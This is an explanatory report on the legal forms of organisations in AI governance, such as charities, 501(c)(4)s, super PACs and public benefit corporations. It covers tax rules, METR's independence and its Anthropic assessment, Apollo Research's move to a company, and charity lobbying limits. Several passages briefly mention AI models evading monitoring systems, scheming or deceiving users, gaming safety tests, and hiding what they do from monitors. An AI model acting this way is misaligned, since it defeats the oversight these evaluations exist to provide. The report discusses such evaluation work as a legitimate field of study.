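# Nonprofits in AI governance compared with for-profit labs and advocacy groups

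## The legal forms and how they differ

AI governance is the work of shaping how people build, test and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards and checks on the companies that develop it. In practice, it consists of four kinds of work. Researchers study which policies would reduce the risks and what downsides those policies would have. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Advocates draft laws and try to get legislatures to pass them. Directors and trustees oversee a lab from within, with power over what the company does. Technical research on making models safer is a related field with many of the same employers, but it is not governance in this sense.

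Most of the organisations covered here are in the United States, so they mostly choose among the forms available under US law: a charity, an advocacy nonprofit, a trade association, a political committee or a company. The legal form determines who may take money out of the organisation, whether donors get a tax deduction, how much it may lobby for legislation and how much outsiders can find out about it.

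### Nonprofit status, tax exemption and public purpose

The Congressional Research Service warns in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) against using "nonprofit", "tax-exempt" and "charitable" interchangeably, as people often do. The distinction matters in AI, where some of the best-known labs have both a public mission and shareholders.

Nonprofit status comes from state corporate law. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, as the law firm Venable explains in *The Difference Between Nonprofit and Tax-Exempt Status* (1999), but it may not pay the surplus out to owners or insiders. It typically has no shareholders, and its assets must go towards its purpose. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And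 Threat Research*. METR kept the other $5.4 million for later work and could not pay it out as a dividend.

Tax exemption comes from federal law, and a nonprofit does not get it automatically. An organisation has to meet the conditions of the federal tax code as well as those of its state, according to *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Most charities must apply and wait for the IRS to recognise them. A group that fails to file its yearly return three years running loses its exemption, but it can remain a nonprofit because its state charter is separate. An exempt charity that runs a business unrelated to its purpose still files a separate return for that business and may owe tax on it.

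A public purpose is separate from nonprofit status. A company with shareholders can write one into its charter, and a nonprofit can be exempt from tax without having much of one. The federal tax code's list of exempt organizations, for example, includes chambers of commerce and professional football leagues.

The names add to the confusion. In California, a "nonprofit public benefit corporation" has no owners. People may form one "for any public or charitable purposes", according to the California Corporations Code's *Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporations* (1980), and most are charities. Its founding articles must state that it does not exist for anyone's private gain, a requirement that National Law Review's *Must A Nonprofit Abnegate Private Gain?* (2022) says is particular to this kind of California nonprofit. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, a "public benefit corporation"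 is a for-profit company with stockholders, under the definition in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. At OpenAI, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Readers who see "public benefit" in a name can tell which kind of organisation it is by checking whether anyone owns shares.

### Public charities and private foundations

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities, which are organisations with charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes, including "testing for public safety". Their main advantage is that donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. A fully deductible gift of $100,000 costs a donor in the 35% tax bracket $65,000. In exchange, charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, which they can choose to have measured by a spending formula, and may not support or oppose political candidates.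 The IRS enforces these conditions, while a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf.

Every charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity gets its money from many donors or from government. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or firm, and more often gives grants than does the work itself. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, a charity is a private foundation by default unless it asks for public charity status and qualifies.

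METR files the ordinary Form 990, the yearly public return for tax-exempt organisations, rather than the version for private foundations. Gifts made up 99.7% of its 2024 revenue. METR's *Why donate?* describes a wide range of independent donors as part of what keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models. The Good Ventures Foundation, by contrast, is a private foundation. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that has worked closely with it, describes it as a philanthropic foundation founded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

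Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities because of what they do. A policy institute or a testing group generally has to qualify by its funding, through the public support test. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two versions of the test, both calculated over five years. The version for charities that rely on donations requires at least a third of support to come from the public. Government grants and money from nonprofit funding intermediaries count toward that third, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test*. The other version is for charities that also earn fees from their mission work. It requires more than a third of support to come from gifts and those fees combined, and allows no more than a third to come from investments and unrelated business.

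The donations version of the public support test limits how much of a large donor's giving counts. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the period, the base given in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Public Support Tests*. Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, $6.5 million of it from one donor. Only $200,000 of that donor's money counts. If the remaining $3.5 million comes from fifty people who give $70,000 each, all of it counts, public support is $3.7 million or 37%, and the charity passes. If it comes instead from five people who give $700,000 each, only $1 million of their gifts counts, public support is 12%, and the charity fails the one-third test. Because it has at least 10% public support, it can still argue from its circumstances, such as how widely it raises money, that it is public in character.

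Two other rules make the test easier to pass. A charity can exclude a large, unexpected gift from a disinterested donor from both the numerator and the denominator, so that one such gift does not turn it into a private foundation. A new charity also does not have to show actual public support until its sixth tax year, according to training slides in the IRS's *Exempt Organization*. This helps the many young groups in the field.

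Nonprofit Issues points out that a single donor could in theory supply two thirds of a public charity's support if all the rest qualified as public support. Public charity status is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. To judge whether an AI policy group could risk displeasing its main funder, a reader has to look at the size of its largest gifts, and the public copy of a public charity's tax return generally leaves out the donors' names.

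Private foundations face tighter rules because a small group controls the money. Each year they must pay out a minimum that is in effect about 5% of the value of their investments, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. A foundation with $1 billion invested has to spend roughly $50 million a year on grants and other charitable work. If it falls $10 million short, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, or $3 million, for each year the shortfall remains. If it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it owes a further tax of 100%, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A foundation can carry excess payouts forward for five years, and can set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

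The limit on business holdings matters more for AI. A private foundation and its insiders ("disqualified persons" in tax law) may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, according to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*. If a founder keeps 15% of the votes, the foundation can hold up to 5%. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company, and a foundation may hold up to 2% whatever its insiders own. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* sets the tax for exceeding the limit at 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if the foundation still does not sell. Congress wrote the rule in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving it into a foundation, according to IRS guidance.

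A private foundation generally cannot keep a controlling block of voting shares. Together with the support test, this makes it harder for a charity to hold an AI company in trust for the public. A charity that controls a lab, as the OpenAI Foundation does, has a strong reason to stay a public charity, but one funded mainly by a single founder may struggle to do so.

Private foundations also owe tax on any spending on lobbying, however small, and the public can see their donors' names.

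### Forms built for advocacy and elections

A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, cannot offer its donors a tax deduction, but it has more political freedom than a charity. It may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves its purpose. Lobbying may even be its only activity, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025). It may also campaign for candidates, though not as its main activity. It is also easier to set up, because founders generally have to notify the IRS within 60 days, whereas a charity has to apply.

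Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington for particular AI bills, is a 501(c)(4). Its sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3) that keeps to policy research and education. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes a division of labour that closely follows the tax rules. The charity raises deductible money for research, and the 501(c)(4) does the lobbying and political work. The Senate's lobbying register lists Americans for Responsible Innovation as its own client.

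Trade associations, which are also nonprofits, fall under section 501(c)(6). They may lobby without limit, but they exist to serve a line of business. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up in 2023, has this status. Its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. Yet the Forum's *Our mission* describes a public aim, the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, and rules out lobbying. The ban on lobbying is the Forum's own policy, which its members could change, but a reader who saw only the words "industry-supported non-profit" might take it for a legal duty.

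A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It falls under a different section of the tax code, 527, and reports to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future is the largest example in AI policy. It is backed by tech executives and investors who favour rapid development and lighter regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It received $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026 and had $51.1 million in hand at the end of March, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026).

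A super PAC and a 501(c)(4) differ most in disclosure. Anyone can look up who funds the super PAC Leading the Future. The money tracker Citation Needed lists a gift of $12.5 million from the investor Marc Andreessen on February 11, 2026. The same network includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns against stricter AI regulation and does not have to disclose its donors to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Growth of the Tax-Exempt Sector* notes that a 501(c)(4) does not have to give its donors' names to the IRS either.

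### Companies with a public purpose

Like an ordinary company, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) raises money by selling shares, can pay dividends, and pays income tax. But its charter also names a public benefit, which directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a PBC. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this balancing duty. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

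### The forms side by side

What people call one organisation can include several of these legal forms. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly named Open Philanthropy, recommends grants that come from a public charity, a 501(c)(4), donor-advised funds and the Good Ventures Foundation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of its staff work at two other entities, a nonprofit research organisation and a limited liability company, neither of which makes grants. Whether Coefficient Giving may lobby therefore depends on which entity pays.

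The tax rules in the table follow the Congressional Research Service and Chung.

| | Public charity | Private foundation | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(6) trade association | Super PAC | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR | Good Ventures Foundation | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Frontier Model Forum | Leading the Future | Anthropic |
| Owners | None | None | None | None, but has member firms | None | Shareholders |
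| Use of surplus | Charitable purpose only | Charitable purpose only, with a minimum yearly payout | Social welfare purpose | Members' common business interest | Elections | Reinvestment or payment to shareholders |
| Deductible gifts | Yes | Yes, on less favourable terms | Generally no | No; dues can be a business expense, minus the share spent on lobbying | No | No |
| Lobbying | Limited amount | Tax on any spending | No limit if it serves the purpose | No limit if it serves the purpose | Not its function | No limit in tax law |
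| Campaigning for candidates | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, but not as main activity | Allowed, but not as main activity | Main activity, with no spending limit | Independent spending allowed; no gifts to federal candidates |
| Public disclosure | Form 990, without donors' names | Form 990-PF, with donors' names | Form 990, without donors' names | Form 990, without donors' names | Donors and spending | Report to shareholders at least every two years; much more if listed on an exchange |
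| Main enforcer | IRS, state attorney general | IRS, state attorney general | IRS, and the attorney general in many states | IRS | Federal Election Commission | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

### Working under another charity's exemption

A new project can delay choosing a legal form by using fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes the project under its own tax exemption. Donors make deductible gifts to the sponsor, which holds the money, answers to the IRS for how the project uses it, and usually keeps a percentage as a fee. In the closest arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs its staff and signs its contracts. In a looser one, the project is a separate entity, and the sponsor makes grants to it after checking that the work fits a charitable purpose. In both cases, the sponsor has to keep real control over the funds. If it merely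 passes donations along, it puts the donors' deductions and its own exemption at risk.

Fiscal sponsorship saves a small team months of paperwork and the cost of running its own accounts and payroll, but it makes the team dependent on the sponsor. The sponsor's board has final authority over spending, any lobbying by an in-house project counts toward the sponsor's lobbying limit, and problems at the sponsor affect every project it houses.

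METR started in much this way, as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests. An old fundraising page, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, shows $20,544 raised from 20 supporters under the Center's name and tax number. By 2024 METR was filing its own tax return. Its net assets at the end of that year exactly equalled the year's surplus, so on paper it had begun the year with no net assets.

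## The ban on paying out profits: what it gains in trust and costs in money

A nonprofit cannot pay its surplus to the people who control it. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, makes the best-known economic case for accepting that handicap. His argument concerns goods whose quality the person paying cannot judge, and tests of AI models fit that description well.

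### Hansmann's argument

Hansmann began with what keeps sellers honest in an ordinary market. Buyers can compare offers before they pay. They can agree clearly with the seller on what they will get, and they can find out afterwards whether they got it and seek redress if they did not. He used the term "contract failure" for cases where these conditions break down. The argument then goes as follows:

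1. For some goods and services, the person paying cannot tell, at reasonable cost, what the organisation delivered.
2. An organisation in that position can deliver less than it promised and keep its customers or donors.
3. In a for-profit firm, the money saved belongs to the owners, so they have a reason to cheat.
4. In a nonprofit, the people in control may not take the saving out, so they have less reason to cheat.
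5. People who cannot judge quality therefore do better, other things being equal, to deal with a nonprofit, even if it is somewhat less efficient.

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) grouped its examples under payment on behalf of a third party, public goods, and complex personal services. Overseas relief is an example of the first kind, because a donor pays for food for strangers in another country and never learns whether it arrived.

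The fourth premise is the most open to attack. Managers can take a benefit as salary, perks or an easy life, and they can cut corners for reasons unrelated to money. Contract failure is still a common starting point in the legal literature. Hwang and Lund (2025) begin with it, then discuss its limits, when they ask why nonprofit enterprise has spread. But *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that it is a methodological mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. This argument has some merit, because a manager who gains little by cheating may also lose little if caught, and then the smaller gain doesn't show that the manager is more trustworthy.

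*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects more narrowly that Hansmann conflated donors with customers. It argues that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. A lab that commissions an AI evaluation has the staff and data to judge the evaluator's work, while donors and the public do not. Hansmann's argument therefore supports the nonprofit form much more strongly for an evaluator whose reports the public relies on than for one that works privately for a lab.

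### How US law enforces the ban

If insiders could vote themselves large salaries, the fourth premise would be false. Federal tax law therefore backs up the state-law ban with rules against less obvious ways of taking money out.

Section 501(c)(3) prohibits private inurement, which means that no part of a charity's net earnings may benefit a "private shareholder or individual". In practice, the rule covers insiders, such as founders, directors, officers and their families. A charity can pay them reasonably for real work, but it breaks the rule if it rents an office from its founder at twice the market rate or sells an asset to a director for less than it is worth. Even a small amount breaks the rule, and the penalty is loss of the tax exemption.

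The private benefit rule covers outsiders as well. A charity has to serve the public, and any benefit to private parties must be incidental to that. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the US Tax Court denied exemption to a school for campaign workers because its graduates went almost entirely to Republican campaigns, even though no insider had profited. In Revenue Ruling 68-373 (1968), the IRS refused exemption to a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, because the work chiefly served the manufacturers. A charity that tested unreleased AI models for a fee and reported only to the lab would look rather similar, while one that published its findings would have a better case for exemption.

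Losing tax-exempt status is a drastic penalty for one inflated salary, so in 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the individuals involved. Suppose a charity pays its director $900,000 when comparable organisations pay $600,000 for the same job. The director must return the excess $300,000 with interest and owes a tax of 25% of it, or $75,000. A director who does not return the money in time owes a further 200% of the excess, or $600,000. Board members who knowingly approved the deal together owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. The same tax applies to 501(c)(4)s. Private foundations face a stricter rule, which allows reasonable pay but bans most other dealings with insiders, even on fair terms.

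A board can protect itself when setting pay if members without a conflict of interest approve the amount, rely on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then has to show that the pay was unreasonable. The comparison may include for-profit companies, so a nonprofit that evaluates AI can cite what labs pay. Under section 4960, a charity also owes a 21% tax on any pay above $1 million a year, so paying a researcher $1.5 million would add $105,000 in tax.

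### Who can check a test of an AI model?

In a typical evaluation, a lab gives an outside group access to a model, often before release. The group tests whether the model can, for example, carry out long tasks on its own or evade the systems that monitor it, and then writes a report. The public cannot repeat the work without the unreleased model, the internal logs and the details of training.

Even an expert reader would struggle to judge the result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

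So the first two of Hansmann's premises hold strongly. The next two are more doubtful, because profit is only one thing that could bias an evaluator's judgment. The lab under test often pays for the test, and always controls access to the model. A nonprofit that lives on lab fees wants the next contract as much as a company does, since its staff's jobs depend on it. An evaluator that finds other money can refuse the fees, but it cannot give itself access to the model or the right to publish its findings.

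### METR and the redacted evidence

METR goes further than the law requires by taking no payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that the organization had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times its revenue for all of 2024.

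METR now refuses gifts from lab employees, but its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that it was open to them as long as the givers were not senior decision-makers and the gifts totaled less than half of its funding. METR still accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which labs bill for the use of their models. Barnes listed free access among the incentives to which METR was "definitely not immune".

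The most ambitious test of this arrangement so far ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens.

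METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

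Outsiders can follow only part of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

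The reason may well be genuine, since a lab has a legitimate interest in keeping research methods from competitors, and many people who worry about AI risk would not want those methods to spread either. But readers still have to trust METR on the most important points. METR's nonprofit status, its refusal of fees and its record of disagreeing with Anthropic give them some grounds to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a view that a tester trying to please the company would have had reason to leave out.

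METR's access to AI labs has improved a great deal over the years, but its legal form does not explain why. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations and says it should not be called auditing. By October 2026, Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's team worked within a nonprofit throughout. Its access improved because the labs became willing to allow more, and they could still withdraw it.

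SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few people for the job, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. Gyges also disputes that METR is financially independent. The labs give it free tokens, which Gyges says are worth millions of dollars and are the labs' main product. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone understood in advance where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

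Personal ties are another concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar complaints about METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. People in the field say that the field has always been small, and that former lab employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

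Friendship and shared outlook can affect a judgment even when no money is involved, and Hansmann's argument does not address them. Conflict-of-interest rules do, and METR has a published policy to limit conflicts and disclose those that remain. Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR publicly questioned Anthropic's reading of its own threshold. That episode weakens the claim that METR cannot act independently, but not the claim that it can work only as long as Anthropic allows it.

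### Evaluators that charge for their work

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or scheme against their users, takes the opposite view on fees and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents this as part of building an evaluation industry modelled on older ones. To limit the conflict of interest, it refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation.

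Nonprofits can charge labs too. In *Support us*, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI lists among its past work model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Someone judging an evaluator's independence would learn more from its client list than from its tax status.

Financial auditing, in which public companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, is the obvious precedent for paid scrutiny, but it is only partly reassuring. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress decided that auditors' professional standards were not enough. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, hires the auditor. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, the lead partner must rotate off after five years, and a separate oversight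 board inspects the audit firms. Congress let audit firms remain for-profit and regulated their relationship with clients instead.

Demand for AI auditors is arriving before any such system exists. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

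It is not clear who will audit the six companies. METR's study of one question at one company took two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Six such studies at once would take fifteen of its roughly 35 staff, and a real audit would cover far more than one question. *The situation we are in*, by Haggstrom, quotes a statement describing METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. METR doesn't accept fees, which makes the shortage harder to fix. If the six companies spend heavily on auditors, firms that charge can use the money to hire, while METR has to find donors for every new post.

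Large commercial firms have the staff to evaluate AI systems. Anthropic already works with the consultancy Accenture, alongside METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations focus too much on performance. These newcomers may benefit from the view among some White House officials and AI executives that the established safety groups are too close to the top labs.

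Anthropic does not require an evaluator to be a nonprofit. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should be independent of the company they evaluate, holding no equity in it and not depending on it financially or operationally. A big consultancy may meet the independence requirement more easily than a small charity, since no single lab provides much of its income. But it may know less about how evaluations of advanced models go wrong, and Anthropic asks for that expertise too. A consultancy that hopes to sell the lab other services also has a reason to evaluate it favorably, a problem Congress tried to address in auditing after Enron.

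Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before there is anything to audit. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted standards, but AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could check. Until they do, "audited" could mean almost anything, and an auditing firm that wants repeat business will be tempted to choose a meaning that suits its client. Hansmann described a similar problem in other markets, where sellers can profit by delivering less than they promised because buyers cannot judge the quality of what they receive.

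### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, which had worked under a fiscal sponsor, announced on January 20, 2026, that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. The main reason it gave was that it expected demand for its safety research and evaluations to keep rising, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It also wanted to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and raised a first round of investment led by the venture capital firm 50Y.

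The non-distribution rule affected how Apollo made the move but did not stop it. A charity cannot give its assets to a company whose owners will profit from them. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought that property from the nonprofit at the firm's valuation. The nonprofit's remaining funds are to go towards its original mission, for example by supporting the wider field of evaluations. Apollo says it had been telling its philanthropic funders since 2023 that such a change might come.

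To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved two "mission seats" on its planned larger board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The board had three seats at the time, including one mission seat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI risk, was the first to hold it.

The change leaves Apollo with a conflict of interest that METR does not have. Apollo is offering its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and it also evaluates models for some companies of this kind. It could lose a product sale by giving a harsh evaluation. Keeping its research and product teams separate helps, but both teams work for the same shareholders. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules, published two months before the change, cover fees, grants and investments but do not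 mention product sales.

Luthien, a smaller safety group that builds for the same coding-agent market, made a similar move in early 2026 for more practical reasons. Luthien said it had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies, found grant cycles too slow, and was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax-deductible status. A founder who has willing customers and wants to move quickly can end up leaving the nonprofit form, though none of this shows that the form is bad for evaluators.

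### What the ban costs

A nonprofit can borrow, charge fees and ask for gifts, but it cannot raise money by selling shares in its future profit. This limit hardly matters to a policy institute with twenty staff, but it matters a great deal to an organization that needs billions of dollars before it earns much revenue.

OpenAI is the extreme case. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion when they set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received only about $130 million in donations over the following years. OpenAI says donations could not keep pace with the cost of computing power and talent. It wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that by 2017 the founders expected to need billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them thought a nonprofit could raise. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019.

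OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case for the 2025 restructuring. He told reporters that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do" (Fortune, 2025). *The OpenAI Governance Transition* reports that SoftBank agreed in April 2025 to invest $40 billion, with part of the money depending on OpenAI completing this restructuring or a similar one.

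OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, since it justifies a structure that made its investors and employees rich. The account also does little to explain why so much of the $1 billion never arrived. Still, SoftBank's single investment was about 300 times everything OpenAI had raised in gifts. The difficulty of raising enough money through donations matters for building frontier models, but not for most governance work. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, more than half of what OpenAI raised in its entire time as a donation-funded charity, and METR does not have to train a frontier model.

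Pay is a more common problem. Barnes said METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained a model. She said fundraising limits recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Nonprofits can still pay well, and METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with top AI labs. But METR cannot offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary at a lab whose value is rising fast.

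Dependence on a few funders is harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on the advice of what is now Coefficient Giving. Large new donors have appeared since. If the estimate is still roughly right, a group that loses favour with one set of grantmakers loses access to a large share of the money in its field, whatever the quality of its work. A for-profit company can depend just as heavily on one customer, but it can also look for buyers and investors outside AI safety.

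New money may make the funding less concentrated, but much of it will come from people who grew rich at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's rule against gifts from current lab employees will cost it more in donations as those employees grow wealthier. Other nonprofits have no such rule, and some of the groups that comment on the labs may come to depend on donations from the labs' staff.

### The argument over for-profit safety start-ups

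Some people in the field think founders choose the nonprofit form too readily. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* gives the fullest version of this view. Manifund is itself a nonprofit that runs a donation platform and funds most of its own work with a 5% fee on donations.

The case for the for-profit form rests largely on feedback. A nonprofit that lives on grants hears from its funders every three to twelve months, and they judge it by a long chain of reasoning about what will help people in the future. A company with customers learns within days, or even seconds, whether anyone wants what it makes. Manifund sees its own fee as a similar form of feedback, because the income stops if donors and grantees no longer find the platform useful.

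The other main attraction of the for-profit form is that it makes growth easier. A company can sell shares and reinvest its revenue without persuading a grantmaker at each step. Manifund expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of good grantmakers can keep up. It also estimates that tax-deductible gifts make a nonprofit at most about 59% richer, and argues that a for-profit form would be worth more if it added a 10% chance of growing tenfold. The arithmetic is right, since such a chance raises the expected size by 90%. But the 10% is invented for the example, and the calculation assumes that an organisation ten times as large does ten times as much good.

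Critics of for-profit safety work would question that assumption. Customers pay to solve their own problems and give feedback about those problems. If a company sells software for monitoring AI agents, its customers will complain quickly when the software misses an agent that deletes the wrong files, or when it raises too many false alarms. They are unlikely to notice whether it would catch a much more capable model that was hiding what it was doing, because that has not happened to them yet. So even if everyone acts in good faith, the company gets better at solving the problems its customers report, hires people who are good at that work, and may in time forget about models that hide what they are doing.

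Defenders of for-profits can answer that nonprofits drift from their missions too. Nonprofits learn to write what grantmakers like, and because results are hard to measure, a group can spend years on work that changes nothing. An evaluation that no lab uses makes no one safer, and a team that has to sell to labs will at least find out what they can use. This is a good argument for tools and for some kinds of testing. But a grantmaker usually shares the founders' goal of making the public safer, though it can be wrong about how to do so, while a customer may not share that goal.

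The two sides disagree less about particular cases than the general argument suggests. Manifund accepts that companies can make money while harming people outside the sale, and that the law does little to make a public benefit corporation put its public benefit first. It says that, among other things, public advocacy and research for publication probably should not be for-profit, and that an organisation set up as a watchdog for AI labs probably should not take money from them. Yet it cites Apollo Research as a group that earns revenue by selling safety services, and Apollo's customers include the labs whose models it evaluates.

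## How much a charity may lobby

Public advocacy is one of the jobs that even Manifund would leave to nonprofits. But US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby for an AI bill, and it sets no such limit on a company lobbying against the bill. A vague rule from 1934 sets the charity's limit by default, but most charities can switch to a spending formula that Congress added in 1976. The formula is the better choice for most AI policy groups, though very few charities of any kind use it.

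### The "no substantial part" test

Under section 501(c)(3), "no substantial part" of a charity's activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation. Nobody knows exactly what "substantial" means. In *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*, the law professor Jill Manny (2012) traces the problem to the Senate debate of 1934. Senator David Reed said the aim was to stop deductions for "selfish" gifts, which paid for lobbying in the donor's own interest. He also said that the wording went much further than the committee had intended, and called the search for better words an "impossible task". Senators expected to fix the text in negotiations with the House, but "substantial part" remained unchanged.

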